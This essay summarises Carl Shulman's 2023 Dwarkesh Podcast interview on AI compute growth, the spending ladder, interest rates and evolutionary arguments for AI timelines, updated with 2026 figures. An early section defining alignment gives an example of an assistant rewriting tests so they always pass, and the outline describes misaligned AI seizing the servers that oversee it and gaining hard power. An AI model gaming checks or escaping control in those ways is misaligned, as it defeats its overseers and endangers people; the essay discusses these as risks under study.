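# Carl Shulman's 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview on the intelligence explosion and AI takeover

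## The 2023 interview and the ideas it assumes

In June 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released a two-part interview with Carl Shulman, a researcher who had spent much of his career studying the long-term effects and dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. They mainly discussed what may happen once AI systems can do much of the work of AI researchers. Shulman argued that such systems would speed up their own improvement and that the speed-up would spread from software to factories and robots. He also argued that systems whose motives had gone wrong in training might overthrow the world's governments by force or deceit, which he called an AI takeover.

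Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* came out on 14 June, lasts 2 hours 44 minutes, and covers the growth of AI, the comparison with evolution, and robots. *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* followed on 26 June, lasts 3 hours 7 minutes, and mostly covers AI takeover, ways of preventing it, and the far future.

### Who Shulman is

Few people outside a small circle had heard of Shulman, and by Patel's count this was only his second podcast. Patel said he invited him because many former guests had traced a lot of their biggest ideas to Shulman, above all ideas about the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI's contribution to AI research makes progress faster and faster until it reaches some limit. Patel did not name those guests in his introduction, and hosts have good reason to praise their guests, so the remark alone is weak evidence about who thought of what first. But contributors to the EA Forum, the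 discussion site of the effective altruism movement, also credit Shulman with several original concepts, including the donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and draw lots for who decides where it goes. Shulman told Patel that he had done few podcasts and so had a backlog of ideas that had not yet appeared in print, which helps explain why people later relied so heavily on two transcripts.

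Shulman is Canadian-American, born around 1980. According to the EA Forum, he took a philosophy degree at Harvard, attended law school at New York University, and worked at the law firm Reed Smith and the hedge fund Clarium Capital. He was also a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of machines smarter than people, and directed careers research at 80,000 Hours, which advises people who want to do good through their work. He first made the calculation that much of part 1 relies on while at MIRI, about ten years before the interview, using data mainly from Intel and other large chip makers.

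By 2023 Shulman was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. Some of his main sources also had ties to Open Philanthropy. It had given grants to Epoch, the group whose data on AI progress he quotes most, and had produced Tom Davidson's report on AI and explosive economic growth, which he recommends. Shulman mentioned both connections. They don't make the numbers wrong, but agreement between these sources should count for less than agreement between unconnected ones.

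Shulman has since moved into finance. Goldman (2025) reported in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* that Leopold Aschenbrenner had brought him in as director of research at Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on the growth of AI. According to *situational awareness lp* (2026), a blog post on the firm's regulatory disclosure, he owns between 25 and 50 percent of the management company. Buchwald (2026) reported for CNN in *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained* that the fund had to sell most of its public holdings at the end of July 2026, after AI shares fell. The fund survived, and the Hindustan Times discussed its next investor letter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*. The losses came from borrowed money and one bad month for chip shares, so they are weak evidence about forecasts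 that run over a decade.

Shulman told Patel in 2023 that he and others had worked out in the 2010s which companies would gain if his forecast about AI was right. They included the chip designer Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. By the time of the interview, he had invested in the broader industry, but not in the AI labs, because he wanted to avoid conflicts of interest.

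### AI in June 2023

Three months before the interview, OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the strongest language model. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then write it. Patel estimated that GPT-4 cost between 50 and 100 million dollars to train. Programmers were using Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type, and some people already described this as AI helping to build AI. Patel was sceptical, and Shulman answered that everything depends on how much it helps. Geoffrey Hinton, one of three researchers who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, had just left Google to speak freely about the danger of AI destroying humanity. The second, Yoshua Bengio, had signed an open letter calling for a pause in the largest training runs. Shulman described the third, Yann LeCun, as dismissive of the whole worry. He found some comfort even in this split, because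 governments would at least not be hearing from every expert that there was nothing to worry about.

### Terms that recur

*Compute* is the number of calculations available to train or run AI, or, loosely, the chips that supply them. Keeping a thousand identical chips busy for two months uses twice as much compute as keeping them busy for one. In the interview, compute also stands in for labour. If a program can do a worker's job, twice as many chips can run two copies of it, each working on a different problem.

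*Effective compute* adjusts that count for better algorithms. If researchers find a training method that reaches last year's test score with half the calculations, the company's existing cluster can do what used to take two, so its effective compute has doubled. If the company also buys a second cluster of the same size, its effective compute is four times the original. Shulman warned Patel against treating the algorithmic part as pure software progress. Researchers find some better methods only because they have the chips to run many experiments, and some gains in efficiency appear only in very large models.

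*Doubling time* is the time a quantity takes to double. A budget that doubles every six months is four times as large after one year and 1,024 times as large after five, while one that doubles every two years is less than six times as large after five. Shulman talks in doublings throughout the interview, partly because they let him compare quantities measured in different units, such as the number of engineers at a chip company and the speed of its chips.

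*Gradient descent* is the procedure that trains nearly all modern AI. A neural network contains a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights, which determine what output it gives for any input. In training, the computer runs the network on some examples, measures the error, and works out for each weight whether the error would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the helpful direction and repeats the process, often millions of times. For a single weight the rule is

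new weight = old weight − (step size × slope),

where the slope is how fast the error rises as the weight rises. With a weight of 0.50, a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. No programmer writes the resulting behaviour by hand. When people rate an AI's answers and the developers train on the ratings, the same arithmetic pushes the weights towards whatever earned a good rating.

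*Alignment* means giving an AI the motives its developers meant it to have. For example, a coding assistant might be told to make a faulty program pass its tests. The developers want a program that works, but the assistant can earn the same score by rewriting the tests so that they always pass. It is aligned, at least in this respect, if its goal is a working program, and misaligned if its goal is the passing mark. A misaligned assistant's work may look exactly like an aligned one's as long as it cannot change the tests.

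### How Shulman gets his numbers

Near the end of part 2, Patel asked Shulman what his working day looks like. Shulman said he spends much of it reading. He also described an odd career, in some ways closer to journalism than to academic research, in which he takes up questions few people have studied and makes a first pass through the evidence, then a second. He complained that academic norms often let people take on narrow pieces of a large question, while nobody has the job of putting the pieces together.

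The habit Shulman stressed most was to look for data early and calculate with it. When people object, as they often do, that a technology faces diminishing returns, meaning that each further improvement takes more effort than the last, he asks how much more. Effort and results both tend to grow exponentially, so he counts the doublings of each. If the number of researchers doubles every four years while the performance of what they build doubles every year, performance doubles four times for each doubling of effort. He calls this relation an input-output curve, and early in part 1 he told Patel that it was the core method he wanted to highlight. For computer hardware, he put the historical figure at four or five doublings of performance per doubling of effort. Returns were diminishing over that period, since progress needed more and more people, but diminishing returns alone don't show whether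 progress will stop.

Shulman acknowledged that such a ratio has a limit. It comes from a period when people did the work and their equipment and budgets were also growing. If progress also needs something that AI labour cannot supply, that input eventually becomes the bottleneck, and one cannot tell at what point from headcount data alone.

When Shulman has only loose considerations on each side of a question, he turns to Fermi estimates, which multiply quantities that can each be guessed to within a factor of a few. In part 1, he estimates what a chip would be worth if it could run an AI as good as a top software engineer. The best engineers earn millions of dollars a year, and an AI can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times a person's hours. Shulman concluded that the chip might bring in close to 10 million dollars a year, against a price in the tens of thousands. That is a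 gap of a hundredfold or more, so even if he were wrong about the salary by a factor of ten, buyers would still want every chip they could get. But the estimate assumes, without testing, that one chip can run such an AI. Much of the interview is similar, in that the arithmetic is usually sound but the assumptions without numbers need checking.

He also tries to make exhaustive lists. In his work on global catastrophes, for Open Philanthropy and before, he wanted to be sure he was not missing a danger bigger than the ones people already discussed. He searched the major scientific fields, from anthropology to physics, the industries that American statistical agencies recognise, and other people's lists of threats, and put the disaster scenarios he found in a large spreadsheet. Most proved implausible when he examined them. For instance, news reports had presented the death of honeybees as a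 possible end of humanity, but beekeepers can breed more bees, and the plants that honeybees pollinate make up only a small part of what people eat. Nuclear war, biological weapons and AI were much more credible threats.

The spreadsheet exercise is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses AI risk as one more doomsday story among hundreds. It is a weaker argument for any particular ranking of the risks that remain, because the ranking depends on the judgement of whoever fills in the spreadsheet. Shulman did say that some colleagues had done similar exercises.

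Shulman told Patel that his views were contrarian and that almost nobody was examining these problems through models as detailed as his. He said he came on the podcast partly to put the arguments where other people could examine them. The interview is a transcript of a conversation, and he qualifies several of his figures with "I think".

### The argument in outline

Companies spend more and more on training AI because they expect each larger model to bring in more revenue, while chips and algorithms also improve. Shulman thought this growth would probably produce, within about ten years, systems able to do much of the work of AI research, even if they remained weaker than people in some respects. Those systems would find better software, which could run immediately on existing chips and so provide more AI labour for the next improvement. Each round would take less time than the one before,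 producing an intelligence explosion. The AI labour would then turn to the physical world, designing and directing factories and robots that build more of both. If training had produced misaligned AI without anyone noticing, people would be handing research, industry and perhaps armies to systems that do not share their aims. Such systems could take control of the servers meant to keep them in check, then use that control to gain hard power, the physical ability to enforce a decision.

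The steps need not all happen, or happen in that order. Shulman considered an early takeover, in which AI has few machines of its own and relies on hacking and biological weapons. He also considered a late one, in which a government gives an order to its automated army and the army does not obey. AI could also transform research and industry and stay loyal throughout, and he put the chance of a takeover well below 50 percent. The process could also stall near the start if spending on AI reaches its ceiling before the systems can contribute much to research. In that case, he expected progress to slow to the pace that ordinary economic and population growth could support.

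## How fast spending, chips and algorithms were expanding AI training

Effective compute grows when companies spend more on computing, when each dollar buys better chips, and when researchers find more efficient methods. Shulman told Patel that spending was the factor really off its old trend. Chips had been improving for decades, but budgets for training AI were growing far faster than before.

### Adding up the doublings

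Shulman took his rates from Epoch, which had found doubling times of about two years for hardware, perhaps a little less for chips specialised for AI, and about six months for budgets. The doubling time for algorithms was less than a year, and a few minutes later Shulman used a figure of eight months. Epoch had measured the algorithmic rate mainly on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs used to test image recognition, so in 2023 it was uncertain how well the rate applied to language models.

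Because the three gains multiply, their doublings add. In an average month, hardware supplies 1/24 of a doubling, budgets 1/6 and algorithms 1/8:

1/24 + 1/6 + 1/8 = 1/24 + 4/24 + 3/24 = 8/24 = 1/3.

Effective compute therefore doubles every three months, growing 16-fold in a year. Half of that growth comes from budgets, three eighths from algorithms and one eighth from chips. If budgets alone stopped growing, the doubling time would rise to six months. If algorithms also stopped improving, it would rise to two years.

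Six months is an optimistic answer, though, because a lab with a frozen budget would probably make slower progress on software too. Shulman warned that some software gains depend on compute. One of his examples of software progress was DeepMind's Chinchilla result, a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data, which DeepMind found by training hundreds of models of different sizes.

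Epoch AI's newer estimates are close to the ones Shulman used. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023 and that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that the computation used in a large training run grows about 5.2-fold a year. For leading language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates 5-fold growth a year, with a 90 percent confidence range of 4 to 6. Chip performance per dollar barely rose until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled once Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up most new spending.

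There are now estimates of algorithmic progress based on language models, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three. Epoch found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed at a fourfold gain each year, which is a halving every 6 months. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a threefold gain, or a halving about every 7½ months. The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it appears, because Amodei's is a guess and the other two measure different things. Epoch counted training calculations, while Gundlach and colleagues used the prices of open models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware.

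| Time to double | Shulman, 2023 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | about 24 months | about 20 months |
| Spending on the largest training runs | about 6 months | 6 to 7 months |
| Efficiency of algorithms | under 12 months, then 8 | 6 to 8 months |
| All three together | 3 months | about 3 months |

One series shows spending growing more slowly than 3.5-fold a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the cost of the most expensive single training run in Epoch's database, which by July 2026 had reached hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. That tenfold rise took a little over three years, or about one doubling a year, while 3.5-fold annual growth would have produced a rise of about 65-fold. Part of the gap may come from secrecy, since labs rarely publish what their biggest runs cost and outsiders can only estimate the ones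 they know something about. Part may be a real slowdown, which a trend fitted to data since 2020 would be slow to show. If budgets doubled yearly and the other rates stayed the same, effective compute would still double about every four months.

### The spending ladder

Patel doubted that the growth could continue. If GPT-4 had cost 50 or 100 million dollars, he said, a model four or five orders of magnitude larger would cost trillions, as much as whole countries produce. Shulman reminded him that better chips and algorithms would provide some of the increase. He suggested taking the growth one step at a time and asking whether the next step would look worth the money to a company.

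Shulman was certain that companies would spend $1 billion on an AI training run. People at Google and Microsoft said that one percentage point of the search market was worth about that much, and large technology companies already had research and development budgets of tens of billions of dollars.

Chip makers could support 10-billion-dollar training runs by redirecting existing factories. Nvidia's revenue was about 25 billion dollars a year, and TSMC, which makes its chips, took in more than 50 billion. In 2021 Nvidia accounted for less than a tenth of TSMC's revenue, and most of Nvidia's sales that year were not for AI. Shulman concluded that the output of AI chips could grow more than tenfold without new factories. Better chips, such as the H100 that Nvidia was delivering at the time of the interview, would help take the largest runs to 100 billion dollars, which would equal several years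 of the big companies' existing research budgets.

A $1 trillion training run would need new chip factories, which Patel said can take a decade to build. Shulman thought high enough revenue could shorten the wait, because if one chip could do work worth millions of dollars a year, buyers could afford to pay ten times as much to get factories built sooner.

Each training run has to bring in enough revenue, or enough promise of it, to pay for the next. In Patel's hypothetical example, OpenAI spends 100 million dollars on a model that earns 500 million, leaving 400 million for a successor that earns 4 billion. The largest potential source of revenue is the world's wage bill, which Shulman put at 50 to 70 trillion dollars a year, out of a world economy of about 100 trillion. A trillion-dollar training run would therefore cost at most 2 percent of annual wages, and he thought an AI that could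 safely do all paid work would justify devoting the whole economy to building it.

That comparison gives the AI's value to society, which is more than its developer could collect. If several companies had such an AI, competition would push its price far below the wages it replaced. A company could also run out of money before building one, however valuable it would be, so Shulman's step-by-step test is more useful than the total.

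### Where companies stood in late 2026

Readers can easily place a company too high on this ladder if they confuse its spending on buildings and equipment, its spending on computing for research, and the cost of one training run.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than 210 billion dollars on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 alone, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expected to spend 720 to 740 billion over the whole year. But this money also buys data centres that will serve customers for years, and some of it goes to leases, power contracts and the upkeep of older systems, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explained. Epoch AI also tentatively estimates that the leading labs do not use most of the world's AI compute.

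Epoch AI reported that OpenAI, which does train frontier models, had committed about 50 billion dollars to compute for 2026, including the compute for answering ChatGPT users' questions. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 at about 5 billion dollars, of which only some 500 million paid for the final runs behind released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. They checked the pattern against two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, that had disclosed their research spending when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated how many calculations each company's published models had needed, converted these into chip hours, and multiplied by a rental price. Final runs accounted for 23 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai.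 The sample is only three companies and the error ranges are wide, but all three spent most of their research compute budget on work other than final runs.

If OpenAI used half of its 2026 compute budget for research and again put a tenth of that into final runs, those runs would cost 2.5 billion dollars in total. A single run might then be near Shulman's first step. Epoch AI had projected from earlier trends that the largest runs would cost more than 1 billion dollars by 2027.

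The answer also depends on what counts as the cost of a run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at 38 billion dollars, plus 0.9 billion a year to operate it. If the data centre wears out evenly over five years, a three-month training run uses up about 2 billion dollars of its value, so one could price the same run at 2 billion or 38 billion dollars. Shulman did not say which measure he meant, but the larger figure fits better with his reasoning about how many chips the factories could make. By that measure, a company that used all of one of today's largest data centres for a single run would be between his 10-billion and 100-billion-dollar steps.

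His claim about redirecting factories has held up well. Nvidia reported revenue of 96.2 billion dollars for the quarter to July 2026 and 115.8 billion for the quarter to October, the latter more than four times what Shulman quoted for a whole year. Revenue overstates the growth in chips, because Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar after production costs. Still, data centres now bring in 93 percent of its sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, so Nvidia has hardly any other business left from which to divert chips.

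Anthropic's financial figures, published as it prepared to sell shares to the public, are a good test of whether revenue can pay for the next step. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* gives revenue of 4.7 billion dollars in the first quarter of 2026 and 11.6 billion in the second. Revenue reached 17 billion in the third, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had slipped back into an operating loss. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure that quarter, compared with 433 million in all of 2023.

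In Patel's example, four fifths of the revenue was left over for the next model. Anthropic had nothing left over in the third quarter, so its next model depends on money from investors who expect later revenue. If sales kept growing at the third quarter's rate, they would rise about 4.6-fold in a year, while Epoch puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold. That margin is narrow, and Anthropic's sales growth has just slowed. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the company has also signed commitments of 895 billion dollars, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Understanding AI calculated that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending.

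### How the climb could stall

Shulman described how AI progress could stall after companies reach training runs of about 100 billion dollars and software progress also slows over the following years. Part of the software progress had come from physicists and computer scientists in other fields moving into AI, and as AI becomes a large share of all research, fewer people are left to recruit. If AI still cannot do much of the research, compute and the number of researchers can then grow only about as fast as the economy and the population. Patel used 2 percent a year as the economy's growth rate, at which resources double every 35 years instead of every six months. Shulman thought there would probably be enough compute and research to produce advanced AI before growth slowed that much. Because society can move such a large share of its resources into AI only once, he put much of his probability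 for advanced AI in the ten years after the interview and less in the decades after that.

Epoch's growth rates can't all continue for long either. The amount of computation in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, while the computing power of all AI chips sold grows 2.5-fold, down from about sixfold in 2023. The largest run's share of new chips therefore doubles every year, and a run that used 1 percent of them today would need more than all of them within seven years. Epoch AI similarly concludes that Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to increase their share of the world's compute for a few years, but that further scaling would then require an economic transformation. Shulman is in effect betting that this transformation will start in time, with AI contributing to its own research.

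Money may run short sooner. A Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, compared the same four technology companies' capital spending with their operating cash flow. Over the first nine months of 2026, spending rose 93 percent to 497 billion dollars, while operating cash flow rose 24 percent to 498 billion. The companies had been able to fund the expansion from their current business, but any further rise at this pace means borrowing or drawing on reserves. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) nevertheless argued from Anthropic's expansion that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for the next year or two, since these companies are among the world's most profitable and lenders know it, but it seems less likely to hold for a decade unless AI revenue grows to match the spending.

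Shulman described chip factories as the physical limit, and expected it to matter mainly once spending passed 100 billion dollars. Memory and power are already constraints. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor, made up 63 percent of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52 percent in early 2024. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from 279 to 390 billion dollars in three months, mainly because of multi-year memory contracts. Buyers sign such contracts when they fear a shortage, but the contracts also give memory makers a reason to expand.

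The largest data centres draw close to a gigawatt, enough to power about a million American homes, and take around two years to build. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

Serving customers takes computing capacity that labs could use for training. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarised an analysis in which Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write, was growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing only three- to fourfold. A lab can earn more now by serving customers, or train a larger model and hope to earn more later. Putting customers first would not end the growth in training, but it would lengthen the doubling times on which Shulman's ten-year window depends.

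### Why markets had not priced it in

Patel asked why financial markets didn't reflect explosive growth if it was so likely. He was thinking of interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had made the argument in detail in a January 2023 post, *AGI and the EMH*. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect what investors know.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save either. Either belief, if enough investors held it, would push up the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting expected inflation. Economists often write the relation roughly as

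real rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + (θ × growth of consumption),

where θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With impatience at 1 percent, θ at 1, growth at 2 percent and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3 percent. Growth of 30 percent a year would raise it to 31 percent. Ordinary growth with a 10 percent yearly risk of extinction would give 13 percent.

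Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were nowhere near such levels. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was further off than many in the field believed or markets were badly wrong. They developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (November 2023).

Shulman chose the second explanation and acknowledged to Patel that his view contradicted the efficient market hypothesis. If investors shared it, he said, AI companies would make up a large fraction of the world's investments. He thought the market was still catching up, much as universities and technology companies had put too little compute into neural networks for years before they changed course. He predicted that shares in AI companies and chip makers would rise first. Interest rates would follow once investors saw that AI could double capital within a short time, because nobody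 would then lend at low rates.

The link between AI and interest rates is disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth can take different forms. The formula assumes that people value future consumption less because they will have plenty of it. If growth brought something money cannot buy today, such as many more years of healthy life, people might save more to afford it, and rates could fall. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) modelled another reason to accumulate wealth, which is that richer households end up controlling more of the automated labour. In this model, rates rise substantially before the technology arrives, despite the extra saving. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the model, which makes low rates weaker evidence against short timelines.

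The first half of Shulman's prediction has come true. Nvidia was worth about 1 trillion dollars when the interview appeared and passed 5 trillion in October 2025. Its quarterly revenue by then was 57 billion dollars, which is a yearly rate about nine times the one Shulman had quoted. The company's value had risen less than its sales, so investors were not paying more for each dollar of revenue, as they might if they had come to expect an intelligence explosion. Five trillion dollars is also at most a tenth of one year's wages worldwide.

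In the autumn of 2026 investors were nervous about the spending. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the largest technology companies lost nearly 900 billion dollars of market value after their quarterly results. Alphabet fell 13 percent. A few days of trading are weak evidence about the next decade, but these shareholders were not impatient for companies to put more cash into AI.

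Long-term real rates have risen as well, though much less. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds was around 1.5 percent in January 2023 and around 2.5 percent for much of 2025. Even if AI caused the whole increase and θ is 1, it would correspond to one extra percentage point of annual growth over three decades.

There are also more ordinary explanations. The Federal Reserve kept its main interest rate above 5 percent until September 2024 to bring down inflation and was reducing its holdings of government bonds, while the US government was borrowing heavily. This yield had already climbed from below zero during 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT. AI may have added to the yield simply because its builders need loans. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued 218 billion dollars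 of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Borrowing on that scale can push up interest rates even if no lender expects an intelligence explosion.

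## Why brains and evolution suggested human-level AI within about ten years

More compute leads to an intelligence explosion only if enough of it eventually produces AI that can do research. Patel asked Shulman why he expected the current expansion to get that far. Shulman answered by describing how he would have judged the difficulty in the 2000s, before neural networks dominated the field. The best evidence available then was that intelligence had already appeared once, on Earth, without anyone designing it.

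### Evolution as a ceiling on difficulty

The brain is a physical object that processes information, and it evolved through random variation and natural selection. Shulman reasoned that a search as large as evolution's, run on computers, should also be able to produce intelligence. Engineers may find a method that needs far less computation, so the amount needed to repeat evolution is a rough upper limit.

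Shulman had tried to calculate that limit with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). The paper starts with insects, because they far outnumber other animals with brains. About 10^19 insects with 100,000 neurons each, as many as a fruit fly has, make 10^24 neurons. Multiplying by ten to include all other animals gives 10^25. Simulating one neuron takes anywhere from about one calculation per second to about ten billion, depending on how detailed the simulation is. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must also run the simulation a billion times faster than evolution happened.

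The estimates ranged from 10^31 to 10^44 calculations per second, sustained for a year. (The inputs for the low end actually multiply to about 10^34, but a factor of a thousand hardly matters in a range this wide.) The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16 calculations per second. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, so at that rate reaching even 10^31 would have taken a century.

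Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Most natural selection acted on traits like resistance to parasites, and the same lethal mutations recur generation after generation. In the interview, Shulman added that gradient descent improves every part of a network at once, and that developers can keep what a network has learned, whereas an animal passes on only a small amount of DNA. Shulman and Bostrom thought such savings might come to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but had no good way to tell which. They doubted that the savings would make rerunning evolution feasible.

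That left them with a looser argument. If evolution found intelligence without extraordinary luck, then skilled engineers who know what they are aiming for can probably find it too. In the 2000s, Shulman also thought that if nobody discovered the right algorithms, neuroscientists could work them out from the brain, and he expected AI by around the middle of the century. He told Patel that AI researchers had turned out to need little help from neuroscience.

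### Whether evolution was lucky

Everyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. They would make the same observation whether intelligence arose on most planets with life or on one in 10^1000. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. If the true figure is anywhere near one in 10^1000, Earth's history was extremely unlikely and no longer supports the upper limit.

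How much this weakens the argument depends on an unresolved question about how people should reason from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. God creates ten people in separate rooms if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You wake up without knowing your room's number. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as though you were a random member of the people who exist, so heads and tails remain equally likely. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you favour possibilities that contain more people in your position, so tails is a hundred times as likely.

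The self-indication assumption makes it overwhelmingly probable that intelligence evolves easily, since a universe where it does contains many more observers like us. This conclusion holds almost regardless of the biological evidence, and Shulman and Bostrom recognised that many people would find that hard to accept. Those who prefer the self-sampling assumption have to look for facts that can't be explained by our ancestors having been lucky.

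Fairly clever animals evolved several times. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses still evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever on separate branches. Our existence required luck only in our own ancestry, so these other cases suggest that the route from simple nervous systems to clever animals is not especially hard. They are no evidence about the origin of neurons, which all these animals inherited, and little evidence about the last stretch to human ability. Humans may have prevented another species from reaching that level by wiping out their nearest relatives and taking over the role of toolmaker.

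The timing of evolution also limits how much luck it could have needed. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Among those who succeed, a lock that normally takes a million years will have taken about as long as one that normally takes ten hours. The time left at the end will be about as long as the time between opening one hard lock and the next. Earth can probably support life for a little over a billion more years, out of a total of about 5.5 billion, which suggests that evolution needed only a handful of very improbable steps. If there were seven, 21 percent of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth. The same model implies that at most one such step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

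Shulman spent little time on the objection in the interview. He told Patel that if the lucky event was the first cell or the first brain, people can skip it, because they already exist and have chosen to build computers. This is convincing for cells but less so for neurons, because artificial neurons might lack some property that matters. The 2012 paper left that possibility open, but the success of neural networks since then has made it less likely.

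### The human brain as a large primate brain

Patel wondered whether there was a hard step between an octopus and a human, since so many animals had become fairly intelligent without advancing further. Shulman referred him to the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who dissolves brains into a uniform liquid and counts the cell nuclei.

*The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) compares the brains of rodents, insect-eating mammals and primates. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as large, because the neurons also get bigger. A primate brain with ten times the neurons is only 11 times as large. Based on the pattern in other primates, a 1.5-kilogram primate brain should have 93 billion neurons, and the human count was 86 billion. A rodent brain of that weight would have about 12 billion.

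Shulman took this as evidence that humans got much of their advantage by devoting more resources to the same kind of organ. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and humans spend longer growing up and learning. AI developers similarly build larger networks and train them for longer, and they had repeatedly found that this brought new abilities. Over 15 years, Shulman had heard sceptics name many supposedly fundamental limits of AI that scaling later overcame. These included Winograd schemas, which are sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to, and catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

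The count is disputed. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) compared several studies and argued that they support only a range of 61 to 99 billion neurons. Roberto Lent, who developed the counting method with Herculano-Houzel, defended the original number in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025), responding to criticism of the small sample and stressing how hard it is to study human brains after death. The disagreement matters little for Shulman's argument. Even with 61 billion neurons, the human brain would have fewer than the primate pattern predicts, so unusually high neuron density could not explain human intelligence.

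The arrangement of the neurons is a more serious matter. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning, makes up nearly 30 percent of the neocortex in humans and 17 percent in chimpanzees. *A Brain for Speech* says it is contentious whether this region grew disproportionately, and reports that it seems to have grown along with other areas that handle complex information. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* accepts that the human neocortex is not exceptional for a primate in volume or number of cells, and suggests looking instead at cell types and the connections between regions.

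Elephants show that the total number of neurons is not enough to explain human intelligence. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human number. But 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, perhaps because of special sensory and movement demands. Herculano-Houzel had also written in her 2009 paper that both the number of neurons and their particular arrangements probably contribute to human thought.

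Shulman can accept all this and keep much of his argument. Whatever changed in the brain's arrangement evolved within six million years from an animal much like a chimpanzee, so it probably didn't require a long series of improbable inventions. But a change that evolved quickly may still be hard for people to guess, so engineers may not be able to ignore arrangement and simply build bigger networks.

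### Why other animals stopped short

If intelligence is so useful and mostly a matter of size, more animals should have it. Shulman's answer to Patel was that brains and long childhoods are expensive, and most animals die before the investment pays off. He imagined a small mammal with a 50 percent chance of dying every few months. If the period is three months, the share of newborns still alive after *t* months is

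(1/2)^(t/3).

Half the animals are alive at three months and one in 1,024 at 30 months. Shulman said that lengthening childhood from three months to 30 would therefore reduce the benefit of learning by a factor of 1,024. But that factor compares the number alive at 30 months with the number born. Half had already died by three months, so the correct factor is 512. His point still holds, because the extra learning would have to make each survivor 512 times as successful at leaving offspring.

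A longer childhood is less risky for a large animal that rarely dies. With a death rate of 2 percent a year, only 26 percent of the young would die during 15 more years of childhood. For an AI developer, ten times as much training costs roughly ten times as much money. Shulman found this contrast important because it means developers can afford to train a network for far longer, relative to its size, than evolution could train a brain.

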